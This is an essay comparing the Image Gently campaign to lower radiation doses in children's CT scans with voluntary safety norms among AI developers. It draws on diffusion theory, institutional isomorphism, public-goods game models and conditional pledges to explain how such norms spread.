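# Voluntary professional campaigns as a route to safety norms among AI developers

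## Background: professional campaigns, children's CT scans and AI development

A professional campaign is an organized effort by members of an occupation to change how their colleagues work, without legal force. Doctors have run many, and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to run their own. In both fields, the question is whether such campaigns can raise safety standards.

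The best-measured professional safety campaign is Image Gently, which an alliance of professional societies has run since January 2008 to lower radiation in children's imaging, including CT scans. A CT scan uses X-rays to build cross-sectional images of the body and gives the patient more radiation than an ordinary X-ray. Few professional campaigns leave records of what participants did, but CT scanners record how much radiation they put out, so researchers can check hospitals' actions as well as their promises.

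### Campaigns, pledges, standards and regulations

A voluntary professional campaign tries to establish a safety norm, which is a practice that members of an occupation expect of one another because it reduces harm. For example, nurses will object if a surgeon closes a wound without counting the sponges, whether or not the law requires a count.

A company pledge differs from a professional campaign in that managers make it on the company's behalf and can drop it, and the staff may have had no part in it. An industry standard is a technical specification that manufacturers agree to build to. Manufacturers have had to make CT scanners display a measure of their radiation output since 2002, according to *Size-Specific Dose Estimates (SSDE) in Pediatric and Adult Body CT Examinations* (2011), a report of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). The state enforces a regulation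 and can penalize anyone who breaks it.

In practice these overlap. Campaigners ask for pledges, lobby manufacturers and sometimes help write laws. Regulators sometimes only give advice. In 2001, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, published *Reducing Radiation Risk from Computed Tomography for Pediatric and Small Adult Patients*. The notice urged hospitals to adjust scanners to each patient's size, but they could ignore it without penalty.

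Campaigners can also try to change a tool's defaults, the settings or formats it uses unless someone chooses others. If a manufacturer changes a default, this also changes the work of people who have never heard of the campaign.

### Why adult settings overexpose a child

The technologist operating a CT scanner picks a saved protocol, which is a group of settings such as the current through the X-ray tube. A pediatric protocol adjusts these settings to a child's size. If the technologist leaves the adult settings in place, the child receives a larger radiation dose than an adult would.

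In *Pediatric CT and Image Gently*, the pediatric radiologist Marta Hernanz-Schulman explains that dose is energy per unit of mass, so the same energy produces a higher dose in a smaller body. The X-ray beam also enters from all sides, and a small body has less tissue to shield its center. Modest reductions in the scanner settings do not fully correct for this. In one series of patients in the paper, the children's settings were about 25 percent lower than the adults', yet the children's doses were 50 percent higher and the infants' 100 percent higher.

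An overexposed X-ray film comes out dark, as the FDA pointed out in 2001, but an overexposed CT image may look perfectly good. If anything, it looks smoother, because more radiation means less grain. A radiologist who judges settings by how the images look therefore has a mild reason to prefer too much radiation.

Reducing the dose takes little more than changing the scanner's settings. Dose is proportional to tube current, so halving the current halves the dose. The FDA also cited a study in which moving the patient through the scanner faster cut the dose by 33 percent with no loss of diagnostic information. The FDA added that none of its recommendations was new.

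Children's CT is a useful test of what a profession can do on its own because the people causing the harm could not see it, they could fix it at little expense, and no US federal law required them to when the campaign began. But too low a dose can spoil the image, so the norm is to use no more radiation than the diagnosis requires, and somebody has to judge how much that is.

### Two measures of dose

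The scanner dose index (CTDIvol) is the scanner's radiation output for one scan, in milligray (mGy). Physicists measure it in a standard plastic cylinder, not in the patient. The cylinder is 16 centimeters across for head scans and 32 for adult body scans. The AAPM warned that anyone who reads the 32-centimeter figure as a small child's dose may understate the true dose by a factor of two to three. Manufacturers had also not settled on one cylinder for children's body scans, so two scanners with the same output could display different numbers.

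Effective dose, given in millisieverts (mSv), is estimated by multiplying the radiation dose to each organ by a weight for that organ's sensitivity, then adding up the results. The weights for the whole body sum to 1.

Suppose a scanner displays 10 mGy, based on the 32-centimeter cylinder, for a scan of a small child's abdomen. The tissue in the beam actually absorbs about 20 to 30 mGy. If the organs in the beam account for half of the total weight used to calculate effective dose, the effective dose is half of that, or 10 to 15 mSv. Halving the tube current would halve all of these numbers.

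The FDA's *What are the Radiation Risks from CT?* gives typical effective doses of 0.02 mSv for a chest X-ray, 2 mSv for a head CT and 8 mSv for an abdominal CT, which is 400 times the chest X-ray dose.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

Radiation protection relies on the linear no-threshold model, a cautious assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely free of risk. On that basis, the FDA estimates that a 10 mSv scan adds about 1 chance in 2,000 of a fatal cancer to a baseline risk of about 400 in 2,000. An identical scan can pose several times as much risk to a young child as to an adult, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Radiation Risks and Pediatric Computed Tomography (CT)*. Children are more sensitive to radiation and have more years ahead in which a cancer can appear.

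In 2013 the biostatistician Diana Miglioretti and colleagues projected how many cancers children's CT scans would cause in the United States, in a *JAMA Pediatrics* study reported by Diagnostic Imaging's *CT-Related Cancer Risk Among Children Can Be Lowered* (2013). They calculated the doses from 744 children's scans, which ranged from 0.03 to 69.2 mSv. Assuming about 4 million scans a year, they estimated that each year of scanning would cause 4,870 future cancers, with uncertainty limits of 2,640 and 9,080. For girls, they projected one solid cancer for every 300 to 390 scans of the abdomen and pelvis.

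The variation in doses matters more for a campaign than the total number of predicted cancers does. The model predicted that bringing the highest quarter of doses down to the median would prevent 43 percent of these cancers, while doing a third fewer scans would prevent 33 percent. Much of the avoidable harm therefore came from the most poorly adjusted scans, and a campaign that reached only people who were already careful would miss it. The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional society, replied that the risks were very small compared with the ordinary lifetime risk of cancer. That is true for each child, even though the predicted national total is large.

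The figure of 4,870 cancers is a projection that applies risks observed in survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan to children who have CT scans. Studies that followed children who had scans provide more direct evidence, which is strongest for blood cancers.

Bosch de Basea, Thierry-Chef and colleagues followed 948,174 people in nine European countries who had CT scans before the age of 22 (*Risk of hematological malignancies from CT radiation exposure in children*, 2023). The risk of blood cancer rose with the dose to the bone marrow and roughly tripled at 100 mGy. For every 10,000 children scanned today, at an average marrow dose of 8 mGy, the researchers expect one or two extra blood cancers over the following 12 years.

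*Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk* (2025), a cohort study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, covered 3.7 million children in six US health care systems and Ontario, and recorded 2,961 blood cancers. Children with marrow doses of 1 to 5 mGy had 1.41 times the risk of unexposed children, and those with 50 to 100 mGy had 3.59 times the risk. One head CT gives about 13.7 mGy. The study attributed an estimated 10.1 percent of the blood cancers to medical imaging, with a confidence interval of 5.8 to 14.2 percent. Children who accumulated at least 30 mGy had 25.6 extra cases per 10,000 by age 21. Fewer than 1 percent of the children reached that dose, according to an accompanying editorial that the blog gutsandgrowth quoted in *Medical Imaging of Children/Adolescents and Risk of Cancer (2025)* (2025).

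The main reason for doubt is that children have scans because something is wrong with them, and sometimes that is an undiagnosed cancer or a condition that makes cancer more likely. The scan may then be blamed for a cancer it didn't cause. The 2025 study tried to address this by excluding radiation from the six months before a diagnosis. A French study excluded children whose scans had a cause linked to their later cancer and found no increase in risk (Kutanzi, Lumen and colleagues, 2016, *Pediatric Exposures to Ionizing Radiation*).

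Almatova, Absattarova and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven cohorts, including the French one, in *Radiation safety and cancer risks in pediatric computed tomography*. Corrections of this kind weakened the link between scans and cancer but generally did not remove it. The French estimate for brain tumors was also very imprecise, with a range from slightly below zero to well above what the other cohorts found, so it contradicts them less than it first appears to. The findings on age do conflict. Almatova and colleagues report the highest risks in children under five, whereas Bosch de Basea and colleagues found that the relative risk of blood cancer rose with age at the time of the scan.

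CT radiation now seems likely to cause some blood cancers in children, and the two large cohort studies agree fairly well on how many. The projected national total for all cancers is much less certain, because most of those would be solid cancers, which can take decades to appear, and both studies followed people for ten years or less on average. The FDA also notes that a minority of scientists think low doses cause no cancer at all. The case for the norm does not depend on the exact figure, since radiation that adds nothing to the diagnosis has no benefit to justify even a small risk.

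### AI developers and what safety means in their work

AI developers are the researchers and engineers who build AI systems, and AI companies employ them. Unlike radiologists, who must hold a medical license and can lose it, AI developers don't need a license or have to pass a professional exam, and no professional body can bar a careless developer from the work. Existing AI laws mostly place duties on companies rather than individuals.

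Several practices could still become norms among AI developers. One is to test a system before release, early enough for the company to act on the results, for example by checking whether it will help a user write malicious software. Another is to document a model's uses, tests and limits, often in a short document called a model card that is published with the model. Developers can also report incidents, so that people outside the team learn when a system has caused harm or nearly done so. These practices depend a good deal on whether staff are free to raise concerns, because an engineer who expects to be fired for calling a release unsafe will probably keep quiet, even when tests have found a problem.

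AI models are somewhat like CT scanners in that a model released after hasty testing can look the same to its users as one released after careful testing. But AI developers have no equivalent of the milligray, no agreed number that every system displays and outsiders can collect, so their practice is much harder to check.

### Four steps from awareness to reduced harm

A campaign can succeed at four different steps, which people who write about campaigns often confuse. Awareness means that members of the occupation know about the harm and the remedy. Stated adoption is what people or organizations say they do, in a survey, pledge or policy. Measured practice is what they did, according to records of the work. Reduced harm means that fewer people get hurt.

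| Step | Children's CT scans | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Technologists know that adult settings overexpose a child | Developers know that an untested system may be dangerous |
| Stated adoption | A hospital reports that it uses pediatric protocols | A company publishes a policy of testing before release |
| Measured practice | The doses that scanners record for children go down | Dated records show tests that finished before release |
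| Reduced harm | Fewer children develop cancer from scans | Fewer people suffer harm from AI systems |

Image Gently shows that a campaign can achieve wide stated adoption without clearly changing practice. By the end of 2016, its website had collected more than 50,000 pledges, according to Hernanz-Schulman. Yet in the same year, Kutanzi and colleagues judged that, after more than a decade of advocacy on children's CT, its effect on clinical practice was still uncertain.

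The number of pledges could not show whether the campaign worked, because it does not show where the signers work. Kutanzi and colleagues report that between 1995 and 2007, about 90 percent of children's emergency CT scans in the United States took place in adult hospitals, often with scanners set for adults. That was before the campaign, so the figure describes the problem it faced, not its results. But 50,000 signatures from staff at children's hospitals would not have reached the hospitals where most of these scans took place.

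The last step, from lower doses to less harm, is even harder to observe. At one or two extra blood cancers per 10,000 children, a hospital that scans 1,000 children a year would cause one extra case for every five to ten years of scanning. Its doctors could not tell that case from the ones that would have occurred anyway. Researchers therefore mostly infer reduced harm from reduced dose, and that inference depends on the reliability of the studies linking dose to cancer.

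## Theory: why professionals would adopt a safety practice that no law requires

A US hospital that scanned children on adult CT settings in 2008 broke no federal law, and nobody could have traced a later cancer to the scan. Social scientists have offered three main reasons why such a hospital might change its settings anyway. Its staff may learn the practice from colleagues they trust, its managers may copy other hospitals, or the hospital may gain more than it loses from the change. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will adopt a safety practice first and who will never adopt it.

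### Diffusion through professional ties

The communication scholar Everett Rogers popularized the theory of diffusion in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). In this account, people mostly take up a new practice because someone they know already uses it. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up once most people know a user, and slows again when few non-users remain, so the share of users over time forms an S-curve.

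Rogers sorted adopters by how early they start. The first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent are early adopters, the two middle groups are 34 percent each, and the last 16 percent are laggards. These percentages are slices of a bell curve, so any practice that everyone eventually adopts has 16 percent laggards by definition. The theory's testable claims are about who falls into each group. Early adopters tend to be well connected, and colleagues ask them for advice. Laggards have few ties to people who have already adopted.

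For children's CT, the theory predicts that pediatric radiologists at children's hospitals will adopt first, since they go to the same conferences. It predicts that general hospitals will adopt last if they scan few children and have no pediatric radiologist to ask. Among AI developers, it predicts that those at small companies who rarely meet anyone from the large ones will adopt last.

Rogers also thought that a practice spreads faster if it is simple, fits existing habits, can be tried on a small scale and has visible results. A lower radiation dose is easy to try, because a technologist can change the scanner setting for one patient and then change it back. But nobody can see the cancers it prevents, and Rogers found that preventive measures spread slowly for this reason. The benefits of testing an AI system before release are similarly hard to see, although a test that catches a serious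 flaw gives developers a result to show their colleagues.

The theory is weaker on people who understand a practice perfectly well and decline it because of the cost.

### Why organizations grow alike

In his early years as a teacher, the sociologist Walter Powell would see students change into business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews, though nobody had ordered them to, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. Paul DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The iron cage revisited* (1983) that organizations behave in much the same way. They called the result institutional isomorphism, meaning that organizations in one field come to share the same form.

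"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes normative, mimetic and coercive processes that make organizations in the same field more alike. The normative process works through the professions, because people who took the same courses and belong to the same professional societies bring the same idea of proper work to every employer. In the mimetic process, managers who are unsure what works imitate organizations that look successful. Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organization depends on, which can be an insurer or a large customer as well as the state, so it doesn't always need a law.

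Radiologists should feel the normative pressure strongly, because they all go through long specialist training. AI developers have no such shared training, but they move between a few leading companies and take their habits with them. Imitation may matter more in AI, because nobody is sure which tests are important. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company that has to write one has an obvious reason to start from a rival's.

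Companies that copy each other's practices do not necessarily become safer. A company that wants to look responsible can copy the document without doing the work, so on this account we should expect more companies to say they have adopted a practice than measurably follow it. Imitation can also spread bad habits, such as scanning children on adult settings, which many hospitals did.

### Free riding among five companies

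The economist Mancur Olson gave the pessimistic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed to it, each member is tempted to free ride, leaving others to contribute. Olson argued that free riding gets worse in larger groups.

Suppose five AI companies can each adopt a safety test. The test costs the adopter 3 and is worth 2 to every company, the adopter included, perhaps because an accident at any one of them would bring public anger on all five. A company's result then depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four adopt:

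| Other companies that adopt | Result if it abstains | Result if it adopts | Result if it adopts and earns a reward of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 |

Suppose each of five companies can adopt a practice that takes 3 from the adopter and gives 2 to every company, including the adopter. A lone adopter ends at −1. If all five adopt, each gains 7, but a company that abstains while the other four adopt gains 8. Abstaining is better by 1 whatever the others do, so if each company considers only its own result, none adopts and all end at 0. The same problem arises whenever a practice takes more from the adopter than it gives back to that adopter, but less than it gives to the whole group.

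Suppose adopters also earn a reputational reward of 1.5, because customers prefer them or good engineers want to work for them. A lone adopter then ends at +0.5, and adopting is the better choice in every row. Any reward above 1 would be enough, because the test costs a company 1 more than it returns to that company. A campaign therefore has to cover only this difference, not the whole cost of the practice.

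However, the reward has to go to companies that ran the test. If outsiders cannot see whether a company ran it, the company can falsely claim that it did, collect the 1.5 and save the 3. Honest adoption pays better only if outsiders expose more than two thirds of false claims, assuming that an exposed company loses only its reward. Voluntary industry codes, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, create the same temptation. Members of a profession are somewhat better placed than the public to detect false claims, because colleagues inside a company can often tell whether it ran the test.

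The reward may also shrink as adoption spreads. If adopters share a fixed amount of praise worth 3, two of them get 1.5 each. A third would reduce each share to 1, which only just makes up for what an adopter loses by following the practice, and a fourth would be worse off for joining.

People in laboratory versions of this game are at first less selfish than the arithmetic suggests. According to Reischmann's *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), groups typically start by contributing 40 to 60 percent of the best possible total, then contribute less over repeated rounds. This is probably because many players cooperate only while others do. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) reports that in earlier experiments conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and unconditional cooperation was very rare. A campaign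 could therefore start well and then fade as its supporters notice that some colleagues aren't taking part. Companies under pressure from investors may be less generous than volunteers playing for small sums.

### Cheap practices and costly races

Lowering a scanner setting doesn't create this trap. It takes some staff time and may make images slightly grainier, but the benefit goes to the hospital's own patients, and the change doesn't put the hospital at a competitive disadvantage. If the hospital values the burden at 0.5 and the benefit to its patients at 2, it comes out 1.5 ahead even if no other hospital makes the change.

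Free riding therefore cannot explain slow uptake in CT. Ignorance or habit might explain it, or hospitals might put little value on a benefit that comes decades later and never appears in their accounts.

Some AI practices resemble the scanner setting. A company that looks for security holes in its own product protects its own customers, and may well find this worth the money. It has less reason to delay a release to check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because it bears the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone else.

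Delay also lets a rival get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative risk measure by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company racing for itself accepts the month only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and only 0.5 points from each company ignoring the risk it imposes on the others. Gan fitted the model to an imagined scenario, so the ratio is only illustrative, but it suggests that the five-company example may be too optimistic about AI.

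Adopting a safety practice can also change a company's other behavior. In Gan's model, when every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies responded by racing faster. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. Combining the same 25 percent share with a common rule on speed lowered it to about 4 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about self-interest. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, they race, and if it is high enough, they hold back without government intervention. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. A safety norm could do the most good in this middle range, since a norm largely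 consists of what people expect of one another. But restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge binds a signer only once enough others have signed. In the five-company example, suppose each company promises to adopt the test if the other four do. If one company refuses, none of them is bound, so it gets 0 instead of the 7 it would get if all five signed. It can no longer get 8 by abstaining while the others adopt. A company that signs also can't end up as the lone adopter, which would get −1.

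The threshold is hard to choose. If the pledge requires all five companies, a single holdout can block it. If it requires only four, the fifth can stay out and gain 8 while the signers get 5 each, so every company would prefer to be the one that stays out.

Reischmann tested conditional offers on 195 people in groups of five. In each round, a player could keep 10 points or put them into a project that paid 6 points to every member of the group. In some groups, players could only contribute or refuse, while in others they could offer to contribute if at least a chosen number of others did. Conditional offers led to significantly higher contributions, mainly in the last 10 of the 20 rounds. *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports the same advantage and finds that whenever groups settled on an outcome,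 it was one the paper's theory predicted.

Outside the laboratory, the condition on a pledge can go unmet for a long time. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states agree to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members together hold 270 electoral votes, enough to elect a president. By November 2026 they had 222, according to National Popular Vote (2026), which campaigns for the compact. In AI, the organizers of the *March to Stop Superintelligence* will schedule their march in Washington if 100,000 people pledge to come. Their website, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lists 1,056 pledges.

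A graded pledge avoids the all-or-nothing threshold. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) proposed that countries pass laws offering to cut their emissions further as others cut theirs. An AI company could similarly offer two weeks of testing before each release if two rivals did the same, and six weeks if all of them did. Heitzig and colleagues noted that this is unfair to countries already acting without conditions, because they have less left to offer. A company that has always tested its models would have the same problem.

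A conditional pledge works only if signers keep their word once the condition has been met. In Reischmann's experiment players could not break an offer, and Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations. If a company can sign and then quietly skip the test, it is back to choosing between 7 and 8. A working pledge therefore has to define the test exactly, let someone check that signers run it, and penalize cheating enough to deter it.

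Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divided the task this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed unconditionally to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would let them verify later promises. Amodei left limits on the speed of development to an agreement among companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

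Such an agreement may be illegal because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause even if every company wanted one. Amodei expected some forms of coordination to need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which is true of measures a company can take alone.

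### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Some findings are consistent with every account. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 AI companies on promises they had made to the US government. The high scorers tended to be companies that had signed early and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. They could be Rogers's well-connected early adopters, members of a network that imitate one another, or the companies with the most reputation to gain.

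An S-shaped adoption curve is not enough to support diffusion theory, because a law that takes effect in stages can produce one too. The theory would have better support if general hospitals in regular contact with pediatric radiologists lowered their CT doses before similar hospitals without such contact. It therefore matters where uptake of lower CT doses stalled. If isolated hospitals changed at the same time as well-connected ones, something else probably caused the change, such as a manufacturer's new default setting.

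Institutional isomorphism is harder to refute, because almost any growing similarity can be explained by training, imitation or coercion. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which one they expect. If training matters, a company should become more likely to test its models after hiring developers from a company that already does. If imitation matters, companies should copy even the useless details of an admired rival's safety framework. If coercion matters, adoption should jump when an insurer or a large customer starts to demand the practice. Lasting differences between companies that hire from the same places and watch each other closely would be evidence against the whole theory.

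Collective action theory predicts that companies will adopt practices that are cheap or protect their own customers, and will neglect costly ones with shared benefits, especially when a rival pulls ahead. It also predicts that companies will keep their promises more often when outsiders can check them. A company that ran an expensive test for years, with no publicity and little benefit to itself, would be good evidence against the theory. So would a group of competitors who all did the same without being able to check on one another.

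## How the children's CT campaign spread through societies and manufacturers

Image Gently grew out of a series of seminars on radiation dose sponsored by the Society for Pediatric Radiology. The radiologists who taught them were worried about the growing number of children's CT scans in the United States, which reached about 4 million in 2006, according to a review of the campaign's first year by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Most of these scans took place in departments that did not specialize in children, where staff generally knew less about how to scan them.

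The society set up a committee in late 2006, according to Image Gently's *Campaign Overview*. Marilyn Goske, a radiologist at Cincinnati Children's Hospital who chaired the society's board, brought in the American College of Radiology, the American Society of Radiologic Technologists and the AAPM, the medical physicists' association. A hospital needs all three occupations to lower its doses, because physicists work out the settings, technologists select them, and radiologists have to accept a grainier image. The four societies agreed on their main message in July 2007, Diagnostic Imaging reported, and called themselves the Alliance for Radiation Safety in Pediatric Imaging.

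Volunteers did the campaign's work, and GE Healthcare, which makes CT scanners, gave an unrestricted educational grant of $30,000. GE stood to gain from a campaign that told hospitals to adjust their CT scans instead of avoiding them. But pediatric radiologists had a medical reason to give the same advice, since a child who needs a scan is worse off without one. Image Gently still acknowledges the grant but no longer accepts commercial donations.

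Nine more organizations had joined by the launch in January 2008, bringing the total to 13. The launch announcement, *"Image Gently" Alliance to Educate Providers to "Child-Size" Radiation Dose* (Cincinnati Children's, 2008), put the four founders' membership at over 160,000 and estimated that emails and society publications would reach more than 500,000 people. News reports said that the alliance represented half a million professionals, but that figure is roughly the number of people the mailings were expected to reach.

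### One request, free settings and a pledge

The campaign's motto was "Be wise. Adjust for size." The announcement first asked hospitals to "child-size" the dose. It also urged them to scan children only when necessary, to cover only the relevant part of the body, and to avoid scanning both before and after injecting contrast dye. Goske reasoned that doctors and technologists who mostly treat adults want to do right by children but can't keep up with everything published on children's imaging.

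The alliance therefore put a library of pediatric protocols on its website for anyone to download. A general hospital with no pediatric radiologist could start from settings that specialists already used. This made the practice simpler and easier to try, and according to Rogers's theory of diffusion, both qualities help a practice spread.

Visitors to the website could also pledge to reduce the dose in children's CT. The pledge was unconditional, which suits a practice that benefits a hospital's own patients whether or not other hospitals adopt it.

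Donald Frush, a pediatric radiologist at Duke University who helped lead the campaign, told Diagnostic Imaging that the organizers did not want to scare people, or to humiliate or punish physicians. They also tried not to discourage scans that children needed. The friendly tone probably made it easier for societies to join, since they did not have to criticize their own members. It also ruled out publicly naming hospitals with high doses, which might have influenced managers who ignored free advice.

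### Growth through the societies

Healthcare in Europe's *The Image Gently campaign for children* describes how each society promoted the campaign to its own members. In 2008, delegates of the technologists' society also passed a position statement recommending that CT scans use as low a dose as reasonably achievable.

The campaign spread abroad partly through personal contact. Kimberly Applegate, a pediatric radiologist from Indiana, discussed it with colleagues while on sabbatical in Australia, and they persuaded the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists to join. By early 2009 every major pediatric imaging society in the world had joined, directly or through a parent organization.

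The number of member organizations in August 2008 comes from Imaging Technology News (2008), and the number of pledges that month comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *Image Gently alliance pushes pediatric radiation dose standards* (2008). The number of pledges in December comes from Ganesh (2009), in *News and Events*, and the 2010 figures come from AuntMinnie's *Image Gently achieves global reach by 2nd anniversary* (2010).

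| Date | Member organizations | Protocol downloads to date | Pledges to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 13 | 2,600 in the first week | – |
| August 2008 | 29 | – | 1,400 |
| December 2008 | – | 9,400 | 1,500 |
| January 2010 | 54 | 15,800 | 3,855 |

The number of organizations quadrupled in two years, but the number of professionals they represented rose only from about 500,000 to 600,000. The organizations that joined later must have been small, or the alliance had already counted many of their members. The 3,855 pledges equaled less than 1 percent of the 600,000 professionals.

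More than a quarter of the first year's downloads came in the first week. Spread from colleague to colleague should start slowly and then speed up, so this early rush looks more like people who were already interested responding to an announcement. Some contact between colleagues did follow. Frush said that an encouraging number of radiologists asked the Duke team for its protocols or for advice.

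The alliance then took up other kinds of imaging. In August 2009 it launched Step Lightly, a campaign on fluoroscopy, the live X-ray video that doctors use to guide instruments through the body. In February 2010 it held a meeting on digital X-rays, summarized in *Image Gently pediatric digital radiography summit* (Don, Goske and colleagues, 2011). The alliance also wrote brochures for parents, which volunteers had by then translated into ten languages.

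According to the FDA's *Education and Communication*, the agency awarded the alliance contracts in 2010 and 2011 for a safety checklist and training materials on digital X-rays, and for better instructions on children's fluoroscopy. Radiology organizations had meanwhile started Image Wisely, a similar campaign for adult patients. It worked with the FDA on a card for patients to record their scans, so that doctors are less likely to repeat one unnecessarily.

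The European Society of Radiology founded EuroSafe Imaging in 2014. By its sixth year, more than 68,000 supporters had signed up, including over 300 institutions, and 128 imaging centers belonged to its network of model departments (Frija, Hoeschen and colleagues, 2021, *ESR EuroSafe Imaging and its role in promoting radiation protection*). Similar campaigns started in Africa, Canada, Latin America, Japan and the Arab world between 2015 and 2017.

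EuroSafe Imaging is a less clear-cut example of a voluntary campaign than Image Gently. A 2013 European Union directive strengthened the rules on recording and reporting doses, and member states had until February 2018 to write it into national law. One of EuroSafe Imaging's main purposes was to help radiologists comply with the directive, so any change in European practice after 2014 could be due to the law, the campaign or both.

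Both campaigns are still running. In 2026 Image Gently introduced a pledge that people renew every year, which should make its numbers more informative, since a running total includes people who have retired or forgotten their pledge. EuroSafe Imaging has scheduled a webinar called "Stop scanning children like adults" for December 15, 2026, so radiologists evidently still see the original problem nearly 19 years after Image Gently's launch.

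### Why the dose display misled users

Hospitals that wanted to lower their doses first had to know them, but the dose index on the scanner's screen was a poor guide for children. The index is based on one of two standard cylinders. The larger one corresponds to a patient with a 47-inch waist, according to *Reference phantom selection in pediatric computed tomography* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), so an index based on it badly understates a small child's dose.

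For children's body scans, Siemens and Philips based the displayed dose on the large cylinder, while GE, Toshiba and Hitachi used the small one when the operator selected a small or medium field of view. The same radiation output might therefore appear as 4 mGy on one scanner and 8 mGy on another.

*Dose Is Not Always What It Seems* (Seibert, Boone and colleagues, 2014) describes how this affected one family. A 14-year-old boy had a chest scan on a Siemens scanner before surgery and another on a GE scanner afterwards. His mother asked for the doses and found that the second was about four times the first. She was alarmed, and the technologist who gave her the numbers couldn't explain them.

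Physicists at the hospital corrected the readings for the boy's size. His body was about 25 centimeters across, so they multiplied the Siemens reading by 1.48 and the GE reading by 0.71. Each result is a size-specific dose estimate, which approximates the dose absorbed by a body of that size.

| | Siemens, before surgery (mGy) | GE, after surgery (mGy) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, as displayed | 4.78 | 17.7 | 3.7 |
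| Chest, corrected for size | 7.1 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Abdomen, as displayed | 4.78 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| Abdomen, corrected for size | 7.1 | 7.9 | 1.1 |

The difference almost disappeared in the abdomen. Some of the difference in the chest was real, because surgeons had put metal bars across the boy's chest and the scanner automatically raised its output to get through them.

The same confusion could mislead a hospital trying to follow the campaign. If it replaced a GE scanner with a Siemens one, the displayed doses for small children might halve without any change in the radiation they received.

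### The Cincinnati meeting

The alliance brought the manufacturers together at Cincinnati Children's Hospital on August 20, 2008, seven months after the launch. GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba sent representatives, as did the FDA and the manufacturers' trade association, the Medical Imaging and Technology Alliance (MITA). Keith Strauss, a physicist representing the AAPM, wanted manufacturers to display a dose index that accounted for the patient's size. Participants also discussed using the same terms on every scanner and storing dose records in a standard way.

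People left the Cincinnati meeting with different ideas of how much they had agreed on. In AuntMinnie's *Cincinnati meeting starts long road to harmonizing CT dose displays*, GE's David Dobson said the companies had agreed to measure dose with a cylinder representative of children and to use the same measures. Toshiba's Rich Mather said only that everyone agreed there was an issue they could address, and that they next had to define the steps. Frush warned that standardization could take years.

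The manufacturers made a more modest promise about training, which was to tell their instructors about Image Gently and include it in their courses for customers. DOTmed reported that Greg Morrison of the technologists' society thought some lessons could be taught very quickly, such as that the dose is lowest when the patient lies exactly in the center of the scanner. Manufacturers' trainers could also reach general hospitals whose staff never went to pediatric conferences.

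### When the scanners changed

Physicists produced a correction for the displayed dose before the manufacturers changed their displays. An Image Gently work group formed in August 2008 tested scanners from four manufacturers and derived equations that worked for all of them. In 2011 the AAPM published tables for converting a displayed dose into a size-specific estimate. In *Size-specific Dose Estimate (SSDE)*, Goske, Strauss and colleagues presented the tables as an easy tool for radiologists. But radiologists had to know about the tables and take the trouble to use them, so those most likely to misread the display were the least likely to correct it.

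In March 2014, more than five years after Cincinnati, Seibert and colleagues reported that manufacturers could still choose either cylinder for children's body scans because no enforceable standard existed. IEC published the first international standard for calculating and displaying size-specific dose estimates, *Methods for calculating size specific dose estimates (SSDE) for computed tomography*, in 2019.

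Manufacturers did become fairly consistent, but mostly by using the large adult cylinder. Chu and colleagues examined 106,837 children's scans from 118 US facilities between 2015 and 2020. The dose reading was based on the large cylinder in 95.7 percent of chest scans and 94.4 percent of abdominal scans. Philips and Siemens scanners used it for over 99 percent of both. GE was the main exception, using the small cylinder for just over half of abdominal scans in children under five.

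This makes scanners easier to compare, which was one of the aims in 2008, but it doesn't help with the other aim, a number that reflects a child's size. GE's practice was more sensible on that point, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, even though it made GE scanners appear to give two to three times the dose.

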